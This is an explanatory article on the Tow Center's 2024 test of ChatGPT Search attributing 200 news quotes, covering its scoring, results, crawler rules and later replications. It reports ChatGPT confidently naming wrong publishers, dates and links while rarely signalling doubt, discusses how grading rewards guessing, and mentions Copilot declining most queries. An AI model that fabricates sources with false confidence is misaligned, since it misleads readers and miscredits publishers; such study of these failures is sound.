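# The Tow Center's 2024 study of how ChatGPT Search credits news publishers

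## What did the Tow Center test, and how?

In November 2024 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, gave ChatGPT 200 quotes from 20 news publishers and asked it to identify the source of each. ChatGPT's answer was partly or wholly wrong 153 times, and it signalled doubt seven times. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), the Tow Center's partner, published the study on 27 November as *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content*.

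The two researchers were testing ChatGPT Search, a feature OpenAI had launched less than four weeks earlier that lets ChatGPT search the web and link to sources. It is a generative search tool, meaning that it writes an answer in its own words from what it finds. A conventional search engine returns a list of links with each publisher's name and headline, and readers have to visit the site for the rest. Readers of a written answer may never visit the site, so the credit in that answer can be most of what the publisher gets. Misattribution, which here means crediting a text to the wrong publisher, article, date or web address, takes that credit away and can also attribute to a newspaper something it never printed.

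### ChatGPT Search at launch

OpenAI released a prototype of ChatGPT Search, called SearchGPT, to 10,000 users and publishers in July 2024. It launched the full feature on 31 October, announcing it in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024). Subscribers to the paid Plus and Team plans and people on the prototype's waiting list got access that day. Other logged-in users got access on 16 December, so most ChatGPT users could not yet use the product when the Tow Center tested it.

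ChatGPT Search ran on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained further for search, partly on outputs from its reasoning model o1-preview. For retrieval, which means finding the pages it would use to write an answer, it relied on outside search providers and on material that partner publishers supplied directly. According to Fortune (2024), an OpenAI vice president confirmed at the launch that Microsoft's Bing was one of those providers. This matters for the test because the researchers used Bing as one of their two benchmarks.

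OpenAI explains how a search works on its current help page, *ChatGPT Search*. The system typically rewrites the user's prompt into one or more search queries and sends them to a search provider. After the first results come back, it may send narrower queries. It then writes an answer, often with links in the text and a "Sources" button underneath. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and the provider receives "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". If a pasted quote is rewritten in the same way, the provider may never receive the exact words. The search may also return a copy of the article instead of the original, or nothing relevant, and the model can still write a fluent reply.

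OpenAI had made publishers fairly specific promises about credit. In *SearchGPT Prototype* (2024), it said that responses would have "clear, in-line, named attribution and links". At the October launch, it said that the feature "connects people with original, high-quality content from the web" and offered publishers a chance to reach a broader audience. It listed 14 partner organisations that had given it feedback, and said that any website could choose to appear. As CJR pointed out, OpenAI did not commit to getting the citations right. The prototype had already made a mistake in a demonstration video, giving the dates when a music festival's box office would be closed as the dates of the festival. The Atlantic, itself an OpenAI partner, found the error, and the trade site Search Engine Land reported it in *OpenAI starts testing SearchGPT prototype, here’s what it looks like*.

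### robots.txt and OpenAI's three crawlers

A website exercises its choice about appearing through robots.txt, a file in which it says which crawlers may visit it. A crawler is an automated program that visits web pages to collect their content. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues later set it out as a formal internet standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The file consists of short groups of lines. Each group names a crawler and then lists the parts of the site that the crawler may or may not open. A crawler looks for the group that carries its own name. Failing that, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, and if there is none, no rules apply. A newspaper that wanted to appear in ChatGPT Search but did not want OpenAI to train models on its articles could write:

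```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The file cannot block a crawler. Koster and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

The example needs two entries because OpenAI uses several programs for different tasks, as listed in its crawler documentation. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search features, and publishers must allow it if they want their content to appear in search answers. GPTBot gathers text that OpenAI may use to train its models. ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's request in ChatGPT requires it, and does not affect what may appear in search. A site can set separate rules for OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot.

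OpenAI's crawlers seem to have mostly obeyed robots.txt in this period. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) measured crawler behavior on the experimenters' own websites for six months and found that OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot both respected the file. The evidence on ChatGPT-User was mixed. It fetched and obeyed robots.txt when the experimenters had ChatGPT visit a page, but it did not fetch the file the one time it visited without their prompting.

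OpenAI has loosened the limits on its crawlers since the Tow Center ran its test. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) records a change to OpenAI's documentation that the marketing consultant Pieter Serraris spotted in December 2025. The documentation had presented robots.txt as a control over OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, but the new wording covered only the first two. OpenAI now states that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user starts each visit. The trade outlet PPC Land took this to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI also now reserves the right to use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both bots. In 2024, it had said that OAI-SearchBot did not collect training material.

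A publisher that blocks OAI-SearchBot can still find its name in an OpenAI product, even if the crawler obeys robots.txt. A robots.txt file applies only to its own site, so it has no effect on copies of an article that other sites have syndicated (republished with permission) or plagiarized. Outside search providers also use their own crawlers, and a newspaper that blocks OpenAI will usually still want Bing to list it. OpenAI says in its current guidance, *Publishers and Developers*, that if it gets a blocked page's address from such a provider, it may show the link and title in Atlas, its web browser.

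### Deals, lawsuits and neither

By November 2024, news publishers fell into three groups by their relationship with OpenAI. Some had signed a licensing deal, a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's content, usually for payment. The Associated Press was first, in July 2023. News Corp got the largest known sum, reportedly about $250 million in cash and credits over five years, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024). The Financial Times let OpenAI use articles on both sides of its paywall for training and for short summaries in ChatGPT, under a deal that provided for links back to the newspaper's site. Correct attribution is part of what a publisher with such terms bargained for. The Atlantic and the New York Post, both in the Tow Center's sample, had deals and let all of OpenAI's crawlers access their sites.

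Other publishers had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, including The New York Times and, in spring 2024, eight newspapers owned by subsidiaries of the investment firm Alden Global Capital. The Times had blocked every OpenAI crawler. The Alden papers objected to the use of their articles in training, and also alleged that the companies' chatbots damaged their reputations by attributing invented answers to their reporting. Publishers were therefore already suing over misattribution before ChatGPT Search existed.

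Most publishers had neither signed a deal with OpenAI nor sued it, and the vast majority lack the means to do either, as the Tow Center observed a year later in CJR's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The Washington Post had done neither at the time of the test. It allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but did not sign a licensing deal until April 2025. The distinction between affiliated and unaffiliated publishers is not always clear. After publication, CJR amended its article to list The Marshall Project, a non-profit newsroom, as a recipient of OpenAI money through an American Journalism Project grant programme.

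### From 200 quotes to a score

In *Evaluating OpenAI Search Functionality*, the Tow Center's description accompanying the data in the study's public repository, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar report randomly selecting 20 publishers across three categories: partners of OpenAI, parties to lawsuits against it, and unaffiliated publishers that either allowed or blocked its search crawler. They took ten articles from each publisher and one quote from each article.

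The researchers used only quotes whose source article appeared among the top three results when the quote was pasted into Google or Bing. Without this rule, a wrong answer might have revealed little about ChatGPT, because the quote could have been too generic to trace or the article might not have been listed by any search engine. The repository has fields for the article's rank on each engine and for whether the article was behind a hard paywall, a soft one or none.

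The researchers then gave each quote to ChatGPT and asked it to identify the source. They recorded the title, publisher, date and web address it gave, and kept a link to the conversation. They described the task as a systematic way to assess whether the chatbot could access publishers' content and reference it accurately. The task is an unusual use of a search tool, and OpenAI later made this one of its objections.

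The researchers also collected the publishers' robots.txt files and recorded which of OpenAI's crawlers each publisher allowed on 13 November 2024. This extended a database by the journalist Ben Welsh, who checks the files of 1,156 news publishers every day, according to the Reuters Institute. Forty of the 200 quotes came from publishers that blocked the search crawler, which at ten quotes each makes four of the 20 publishers. The researchers did at least part of the questioning after 13 November, since one quote came from a letter that the Orlando Sentinel, one of the Alden papers, printed on 19 November. For deals and lawsuits, they used the Tow Center's own database of relations between platforms and publishers. This appears to be the tracker *Platforms and Publishers*, which listed 100 confirmed AI deals by February 2025.

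An answer earned one point for the right publisher, one for the right date and one for the right web address, but none for the title. An answer with all three points counted as entirely correct. The Tow Center did not give the other cut-offs in its description of the data, but presumably one or two points made an answer partly correct and zero made it wrong.

In an invented example, a local paper called the Harwick Courier reports on 4 October 2024 that "the council had known about the cracks in the sea wall since 2011". A Google search for that sentence returns the Courier's article as the second result, so the sentence qualifies for the test. Under the interpretation above, five possible replies from ChatGPT would score as follows.

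| ChatGPT's reply | Publisher | Date | Web address | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick Courier, 4 October, with a link to the article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Correct |
| Harwick Courier, 4 October, with a link to a syndicated copy on another site | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Partly correct |
| Harwick Courier, 14 October, with a link that leads nowhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Partly correct |
| A rival paper, 9 September, with a link to its story about flooding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
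| No source, and an admission that it could not find the article | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |

The study's headline count of partly or wholly wrong answers would include both the second and fourth replies, although the second would lead a reader to the Courier's actual words and the fourth would lead them to a different newspaper. The third and fourth replies score the same, but only the fourth would mislead a reader. For a publisher that blocks OpenAI's crawler, an admission like the one in the third reply may even be the best reply available.

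The points alone do not show whether ChatGPT admitted that it failed or confidently made up an answer, so the count of hedged answers is important to the study. A hedged answer signals doubt, either with a word such as "might" or "appears" or by saying that ChatGPT could not locate the article. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar found such language in seven of the 200 replies.

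## What did ChatGPT get wrong, and did deals or blocking matter?

ChatGPT gave the right publisher, date and web address for 47 of the 200 quotes, partly correct answers for 58 and wrong answers for 95, according to Indie Hackers' *ChatGPT Search misattributes news sources nearly half the time*. The study's own chart, which appears in The Verge's *ChatGPT’s search results for news are ‘unpredictable’ and frequently inaccurate*, counts 47 correct, 57 partly correct and 89 wrong answers among those that ChatGPT gave without hedging. Subtracting these from the totals leaves seven hedged answers, of which one was partly correct and six were wrong.

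| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hedging | 47 | 57 | 89 | 193 |
| Hedged | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| All answers | 47 | 58 | 95 | 200 |

The study's headline count of 153 errors combines 58 partly correct answers with 95 wrong ones. That is 76.5% of the 200 answers, a rate that appeared in the title of an article on the study, as listed by the aggregator Best of AI. Excluding the seven hedged answers leaves 146 errors, or 73%. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) used the study's count of 146 in *The Rise of AI Search*, where they wrote that ChatGPT was "confidently wrong in 146 cases".

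Both percentages include partly correct answers, which some of the coverage didn't mention. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Fails Attribution Test, Misquotes News Sources* lists all 153 responses as incorrect. Indie Hackers' "nearly half" refers only to the 95 answers that were entirely wrong, or 47.5% of the total.

All seven hedged answers were among the errors, so a hedge was a good warning, but the lack of one was little help in identifying correct answers. Of the 193 answers without a hedge, 24.4% were fully correct, compared with 23.5% of all 200, so discarding every hedged answer would have raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Google and Bing give users a clearer signal because, as CJR points out, they usually either show the matching text in bold or report that there are no results.

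### Four documented cases

More than a third of ChatGPT's 200 responses contained incorrect citations, CJR reports. In one case, the researchers gave ChatGPT a quote from a letter to the editor that the Orlando Sentinel printed on 19 November 2024. ChatGPT credited the quote to a Time article about what Donald Trump's election win meant for LGBTQ+ rights. Time had published that article on 9 November, but ChatGPT dated it 15 November, according to Indie Hackers.

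In two other cases, ChatGPT found the quoted text but cited the wrong site. One quote came from a long interactive article in The New York Times about an endangered species of whale. ChatGPT cited a website called DMS Retail, which had copied the whole text without the graphics and without crediting the Times. The Times blocked OpenAI's crawlers, but its robots.txt file did not cover the copy. Futurism had reported in August 2024 that ChatGPT frequently cited copies of Times articles on DNyuz, an Armenian site that republishes other outlets' work.

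The other quote came from MIT Technology Review, which allowed the search crawler. ChatGPT linked to a syndicated copy on Government Technology's website. This is a much milder error, since Government Technology had permission to run the article and the link led to the real text, though it sent readers to another publisher.

Mat Honan, the editor in chief of MIT Technology Review, told CJR that he was not sure what to make of the result. He had seen ChatGPT, Google and the AI search company Perplexity cite rewritten versions of a story instead of the original reporting. Even when such a credit is technically correct, he said, a publisher does not want to see it, and "there's so little recourse". He also worried that most people probably did not know that chatbots make things up, and he thought the small disclaimers in these products were not enough. He did not expect publishers to gain much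 leverage before the courts ruled on the copyright cases, and he noted that the rulings could go against them.

In the fourth case, the researchers asked ChatGPT twice about the same quote from a Washington Post article published on 8 October 2024. The first time, it credited The New York Times, gave the wrong date and attached no source. The second time, it named the right article, newspaper and date, and supplied a working link. Repeated questions typically produced a different answer each time, which the researchers attributed to randomness in how the model generates text. The correct second answer shows that ChatGPT Search could find the Post's article, so the first error did not come from a lack of access.

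### How ChatGPT can name a source it never found

In a generative search tool, a language model writes the answer using the user's question, the text of the pages the search returned, and what it retained from training. If those pages include the right article, the model can take the publisher and date from it. If the article is missing, the model still has a quote with a recognisable subject and style, and perhaps a page on a similar topic. From these it can write a newspaper's name and a plausible date as fluently as it would write a correct answer.

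*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) sorts the errors that systems of this kind make. Several of its categories concern the writing step:

- **Abstention failure:** the model should have declined to answer, but gives an incorrect answer. In one example, the retrieved text covered the right year but did not contain the information that the user wanted.
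- **Parametric overreliance:** the model relies on what it retained from training when it should use the retrieved documents.
- **Fabricated content:** the question has an answer, but the response includes information that neither the retrieved text nor any outside evidence supports.

In the Sentinel case, the search seems to have returned a Time article that somewhat resembled the letter, and the model credited it instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT's first answer about the Washington Post quote, which named a newspaper but gave no source, looks more like a guess from memory or a fabrication. Both explanations are guesses, because the Tow Center's data don't include the pages that each search returned.

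Experiments on GPT-4o, the model OpenAI used to build ChatGPT Search, show the same tendency to answer without enough evidence. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and other models questions along with retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro, itself one of the models tested, judged whether the text contained enough information to answer each question. When the text did not, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered incorrectly when they should have declined to answer.

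Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline to answer. With retrieved text, the share of questions declined fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident. They also found that leading models answered 35–62% of questions on standard question sets correctly when the text was insufficient, which they attribute mostly to knowledge from training. That knowledge is less likely to help with a quote from a newspaper letter that is a few days old.

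The DMS Retail case is different because the page that ChatGPT cited did contain the quote. A model that saw only that page would have had little reason to decline to answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested a similar situation on three small models. He replaced the correct answers in passages with false ones, for example by changing the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer, and instructed the models to decline if the text did not contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 41.6% when the text contained a false one, and 63% of those answers repeated the false answer. A passage with a false answer can seem to contain enough information as easily as one with a true answer. Setiawan's models were much smaller than GPT-4o, so his percentages do not carry over to ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably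 has the same difficulty, since a complete copy of an article looks like a good source unless something on the page marks it as a copy.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead of saying they don't know because developers train and select them using tests that reward guessing. The paper appeared ten months after the Tow Center's test, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

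Most such tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it guesses and zero if it declines, so guessing is better however small *p* is. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point by naming a random date, and no chance if it admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

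OpenAI's article for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

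Kalai and colleagues propose giving tests a stated confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is one point at a 50% threshold and nine points at 90%.

If the Tow Center had awarded one point for each correct answer and deducted one for each unhedged wrong answer, ChatGPT would have gained 47 points and lost 89. Even with no deduction for partly correct answers, its score would have been minus 42, while a system that answered "I don't know" to all 200 questions would have scored zero.

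Web search does not remove the incentive to guess because, according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". They also argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors on facts that follow no pattern. The date a newspaper printed a particular sentence is one such fact, and a model can rarely work it out from the sentence itself.

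The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It fits the Tow Center's results well, but neither group tested it on ChatGPT Search. The Tow Center measured how often ChatGPT answered without hedging but did not investigate why. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to build a product that rarely declines to answer, such as a belief that users prefer an answer.

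### Results by publisher

ChatGPT misrepresented the content of all 20 publishers at least some of the time. CJR reports that it frequently cited articles from the New York Post and The Atlantic inaccurately, even though both had licensing deals and allowed all of OpenAI's crawlers. According to Futurism, ChatGPT also often gave entirely wrong answers about quotes from Politico, whose owner, Axel Springer, had a deal too. Weeks earlier, in October, an Axel Springer executive had said the partnership would help keep journalism trustworthy and profitable.

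ChatGPT had trouble with links even before its search feature existed. In tests by Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news industry, ChatGPT almost always named the outlet that had broken a major story. Its links were most likely to fail when the tester asked for a link to that outlet's report. On a first attempt, it often linked to sites that had summarised the story and had no deal with OpenAI.

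Even with a licensing deal, the search still has to find the right article among many similar pages, and the model has to report its details correctly. *Study of ChatGPT citations makes dismal reading for publishers* (2024), Creative Collaboration's repost of a TechCrunch report, concluded that publishers who hoped a deal would bring more accurate citations were not yet getting them consistently. The examples support that conclusion, but they do not rule out that partners did better than other publishers, because a partner could have frequent errors and still fare better than average.

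Allowing the search crawler did not guarantee correct attribution either. Mother Jones and The Washington Post both allowed it, but ChatGPT rarely identified quotes from either publication, even though every quote in the test led to its source on Google or Bing. Letting the crawler visit a page does not ensure that a search will return that page for a particular query.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI and blocked its crawlers, but ChatGPT still credited it with quotes from other publishers' articles, as in the first answer about the Washington Post quote. Robots.txt cannot prevent this kind of error, because the model can name a newspaper as a source without visiting its site. ChatGPT also failed to credit the Times for its own whale story. CJR concluded that accuracy varied widely and did not consistently match either a publisher's relationship with OpenAI or its crawler settings.

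Blocking cannot account for most of the errors. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 quotes from publishers that blocked the search crawler at least partly wrong, the other 113 of its 153 errors came from the 160 quotes whose publishers allowed the crawler. The error rate for those quotes was therefore at least 70.6%, compared with 76.5% overall.

Futurism overstated how many of the errors blocking could explain. It said that more than a third of the responses had incorrect citations because robots.txt had kept ChatGPT from finding the source. But more than a third of the responses is at least 67, and at least 27 of those must have involved publishers that let the crawler in.

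Blocking could still have made some difference. If ChatGPT failed on all 40 quotes from publishers that blocked its crawler, its error rate was about 29 percentage points higher for them than for the rest. If the errors were spread evenly, about 31 of the 40 answers were at least partly wrong and blocking had no effect. The overall totals are compatible with both. ChatGPT seldom admitted that it could not find a blocked publisher's article. It hedged only seven times in the whole test, so at least 33 of the 40 answers about these publishers' quotes contained no sign of doubt.

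## Was it a fair test?

When the Tow Center asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson told CJR that the company could not easily fix misattribution while the Tow Center withheld its "data and methodology", and called the study "an atypical test of our product". The spokesperson also described what OpenAI does for publishers, but did not dispute any individual result.

### The withheld data

Both sides agree that OpenAI did not receive the data before publication, but they disagree about whether it received the methodology. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar say they described their method and observations to OpenAI. OpenAI's complaint is strongest as a point about engineering. To fix a wrong answer, a developer needs to know whether the search failed to find the article or the model failed to use it, and a general description of the errors doesn't show which. Without the quotes, OpenAI also could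 not check the scoring before it commented.

The complaint became much weaker once the study was published. The Tow Center's repository links to the conversation for each quote, and OpenAI could presumably compare those conversations with its own logs. Even before publication, anyone with a description of the method could do a rough check by pasting sentences from news articles into ChatGPT and seeing whether it credited them correctly.

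### The atypical task

OpenAI was probably right that few people use ChatGPT to trace quotes. The available surveys and usage data have no figure for this, but the uses they record look quite different. Among people in 45 markets who get news from chatbots, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news and 34% ask for summaries, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The Decoder reported figures from the analytics company Similarweb showing that news prompts in ChatGPT were mostly about stocks, finance, sports and weather.

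OpenAI's own research is too coarse to settle the matter. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations and names seeking information as a common use. But the "Seeking Information" category covers anything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026).

The task also reverses the usual order. When someone asks ChatGPT what happened at a council meeting, the model writes its answer from pages it has already found, so it can usually copy the publisher's name. In the Tow Center's test, the model was given text from an article and had to find the source page. Ordinary answers have citation problems too, but often of a different kind. In the user study *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), all 21 participants encountered answers that cited sources that did not support the statements.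 The 76.5% error rate in the Tow Center's test is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT miscredits news in everyday use.

There seems to be little published criticism of the Tow Center's method outside OpenAI's statement. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) comes closest, with the general point that earlier audits of AI search relied mainly on simulated queries, which may not reflect what people really ask. Yang instead analysed about 24,000 conversations from a site where users compare answers from different AI search models. Those questions are more natural, but most have no single correct source to score answers against. The main advantage of the Tow Center's task is that each quote has a known source.

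The Tow Center answered the objection in March 2025, when it published a test of eight generative search tools, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers conceded that the design "may not reflect typical user behavior". They defended it as a task that a traditional search engine does easily, and said they had not expected the chatbots to answer every prompt, but to decline or show uncertainty when they could not determine the answer. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025), a commentary on the March study, anticipated the charge of unfairness and gave a similar reply, that chatbots may not be suited to the task but false information is far more damning than no result.

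This is a good defence of the finding about hedging. Users making an unusual request have little experience of how well the tool handles it, so they need a warning more. The task also tests whether the tool can find the right source, which ordinary questions depend on. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots factual questions about the day's news and traced over 70% of the errors to retrieval. The models usually answered correctly when they found the right source.

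There is also some evidence that the credits matter to people who never ask for them. A third of the chatbot news users in the Reuters Institute survey ask chatbots to judge how reliable a news source is. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people at Northwestern University, who said they scanned answers for names such as CNN to judge credibility quickly, often without clicking. A wrong name could mislead such readers, although a sample of 20 is too small to show how common the habit is.

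### OpenAI's support for publishers

In the rest of its November statement, OpenAI said that it helped 250 million weekly ChatGPT users find quality content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", and that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. OpenAI gave no accuracy rate, so both claims could be true despite the 153 errors. The 250 million were users of ChatGPT as a whole, and most of them did not yet have the search feature.

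OpenAI also said that it respected publishers' preferences by letting them manage OAI-SearchBot through robots.txt. The Tow Center's results do not contradict this. But CJR argued that ChatGPT's inability to open blocked pages "leads it to find workarounds", and gave the plagiarized copy of the Times whale story as its example. The test cannot establish that blocking was the cause, because ChatGPT also cited a copy of the MIT Technology Review article, whose publisher allowed the crawler. ChatGPT may cite whichever copy its search returns.

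In March 2025, OpenAI sent the Tow Center a nearly identical statement about the eight-tool study, with the number of weekly users raised to 400 million. The printed version did not include the earlier complaints about withheld data and an atypical test. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the statement did not address the study's specific findings or the researchers' questions.

### Google and Bing as a benchmark

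The researchers kept only quotes that Google or Bing could trace, which weakens their defence that search engines find the task easy. If they had started with 250 quotes and the engines had found 200, the engines' real success rate would be 80%, but it would look like 100% once the other 50 quotes were removed. The Tow Center did not say in its article how many quotes it rejected, so the study provides no error rate for Google or Bing to compare with ChatGPT's.

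The standards also differed. A search engine passed even if the article was third on the list, which leaves the user to pick it out, while ChatGPT had to name one source and get its date and URL right. A fairer comparison would take quotes without checking them first, run each through all three systems, and count only the search engines' top result. With the ranks recorded in the repository, a reader could at least apply the stricter standard to the 200 remaining quotes.

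The selection rule probably made the test easier for ChatGPT, too, because Bing was one of its search providers. ChatGPT would probably have made more errors with unscreened quotes.

### Repeated questions and temperature

ChatGPT's answers to a repeated question usually differed, as with the Washington Post quote, and CJR said that this "likely stems from" the default temperature of GPT-4o. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a score *z* for each candidate. With temperature *T*, it picks candidate *i* with probability

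*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a model is choosing between the Times, which scores 2, and the Post, which scores 1. It names the Times 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If the quote came from the Post, a lower temperature would make the model more consistent but wrong more often. CJR's criticism that a search tool with a temperature setting gives up consistency for variety is fair, but lowering the temperature would not by itself make the credits accurate.

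Temperature probably contributed to the variation. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a higher temperature made the text of repeated answers more varied for most of the search tools that let users change it. But the search itself can also change from one run to the next. ChatGPT's first answer about the Post quote had no source attached, while the second had a working link, which suggests that the two runs differed before the model began writing. Temperature can also affect the search, because a model that writes its own queries may phrase them differently each time.

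Later studies have found that search results are a source of variation. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same queries to three tools, including OpenAI's, at ten-minute intervals. The cited sources varied even though the cited pages had barely changed. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the wording of the answers stayed similar. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that traditional Google Search returned more consistent sources across runs than the generative tools did.

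The Tow Center has since proposed another cause. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened, and ChatGPT denied the event. The Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid and got a correct answer based on a web search. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the Tow Center attributed the difference to ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search. If ChatGPT didn't search for some of the 200 quotes, it would have had to guess.

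Outsiders cannot yet separate these causes. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put 200 questions that called for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from two countries. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question began with different items 28% of the time. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, pairs of ChatGPT answers averaged 0.73, or 0.82 when both the search query and the cited sites were the same. Changes in the search may explain part of the variation, but answers still differed when the query and cited sites did not. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not tell how much came from retrieval, from how ChatGPT wrote its answers or from OpenAI's experiments on users.

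### What 200 answers can support

The Tow Center scored one answer per quote, which is too few to show how reliably ChatGPT identifies any particular article. Chance affects the overall count much less, because lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel out over 200 quotes. If ChatGPT's average error rate on these quotes was 76.5%, a rerun would usually give between 141 and 165 errors, assuming the product stayed the same and one answer did not affect another.

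A wider question is how far the result depends on the choice of quotes. For 153 errors in 200 independent answers, the usual 95% interval is

0.765 ± 1.96 × √(0.765 × 0.235 / 200) = 0.765 ± 0.059,

or roughly 71% to 82%. The quotes were not fully independent, however, because they came in groups of ten from the same publisher, and articles on one site may share a paywall or a crawler setting. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same publisher, the 200 quotes carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 68% to 85%. The conclusion that ChatGPT got most of these credits at least partly wrong holds either way. So does the conclusion that it rarely showed doubt: a similar calculation for the seven hedges among 153 errors gives a range of about 2% to 9%.

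These intervals do not apply to news publishers in general, because the Tow Center chose publishers at random but also had to fill set categories. This is a sound way to compare the categories, but it makes the overall error rate depend on the mix. If, for example, ChatGPT erred on 60% of quotes from publishers that had a deal with OpenAI and 80% of quotes from the rest, a sample with equal numbers of each would show a rate of 70%. If only one publisher in 20 had a deal, the rate across all publishers would be 79%. CJR itself wrote that finding the true frequency of errors would take "more rigorous experimentation".

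The finding that no publisher was spared holds despite all of these objections, because it requires only one bad answer for each of the 20. But ten quotes per publisher are too few to rank the publishers reliably. If ChatGPT got seven of a publisher's ten quotes wrong, its underlying error rate for that publisher could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Even if the rate were 76.5% for every publisher, chance alone would on average produce one publisher with all ten quotes wrong and another with five or fewer wrong. Some of the wide variation that CJR reported may therefore be due to chance.

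The study is also too small to isolate the effect of a licensing deal. If six of the 20 publishers were partners, for example, the margin of error on the difference between partners and the rest would be about 13 percentage points, or 18 with the same correlation as before. A deal that cut errors by ten points could easily go undetected. Partners may also differ from other publishers in size, paywalls or how often other sites republish their work. The crawler categories are uncertain too, because a site can allow a crawler in robots.txt and still block it with a service such as Cloudflare's. The Tow Center acknowledged in March 2025 that it could not see such blocks.

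## Do later tests find the same?

The Tow Center ran the closest thing to a replication itself in February 2025, when its researchers gave excerpts from news articles to eight generative search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version Perplexity Pro, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek Search, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. They again took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review reported in March that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer.

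Several other tools had the same problems. Perplexity got 37% of its queries wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. ChatGPT cited a syndicated copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News, although USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Broken links were mostly a problem with Gemini and Grok 3. 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. A generative search tool can evidently be built to decline, but Copilot seems to have done so far too often. It uses the same crawler as Bing, which none of the 20 publishers blocked, so in theory it could have reached every article. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles that its crawler should not have been able to open. It may have ignored robots.txt or found the information on other sites.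 As in 2024, a publisher's crawler settings did not reliably predict whether a tool would identify its articles.

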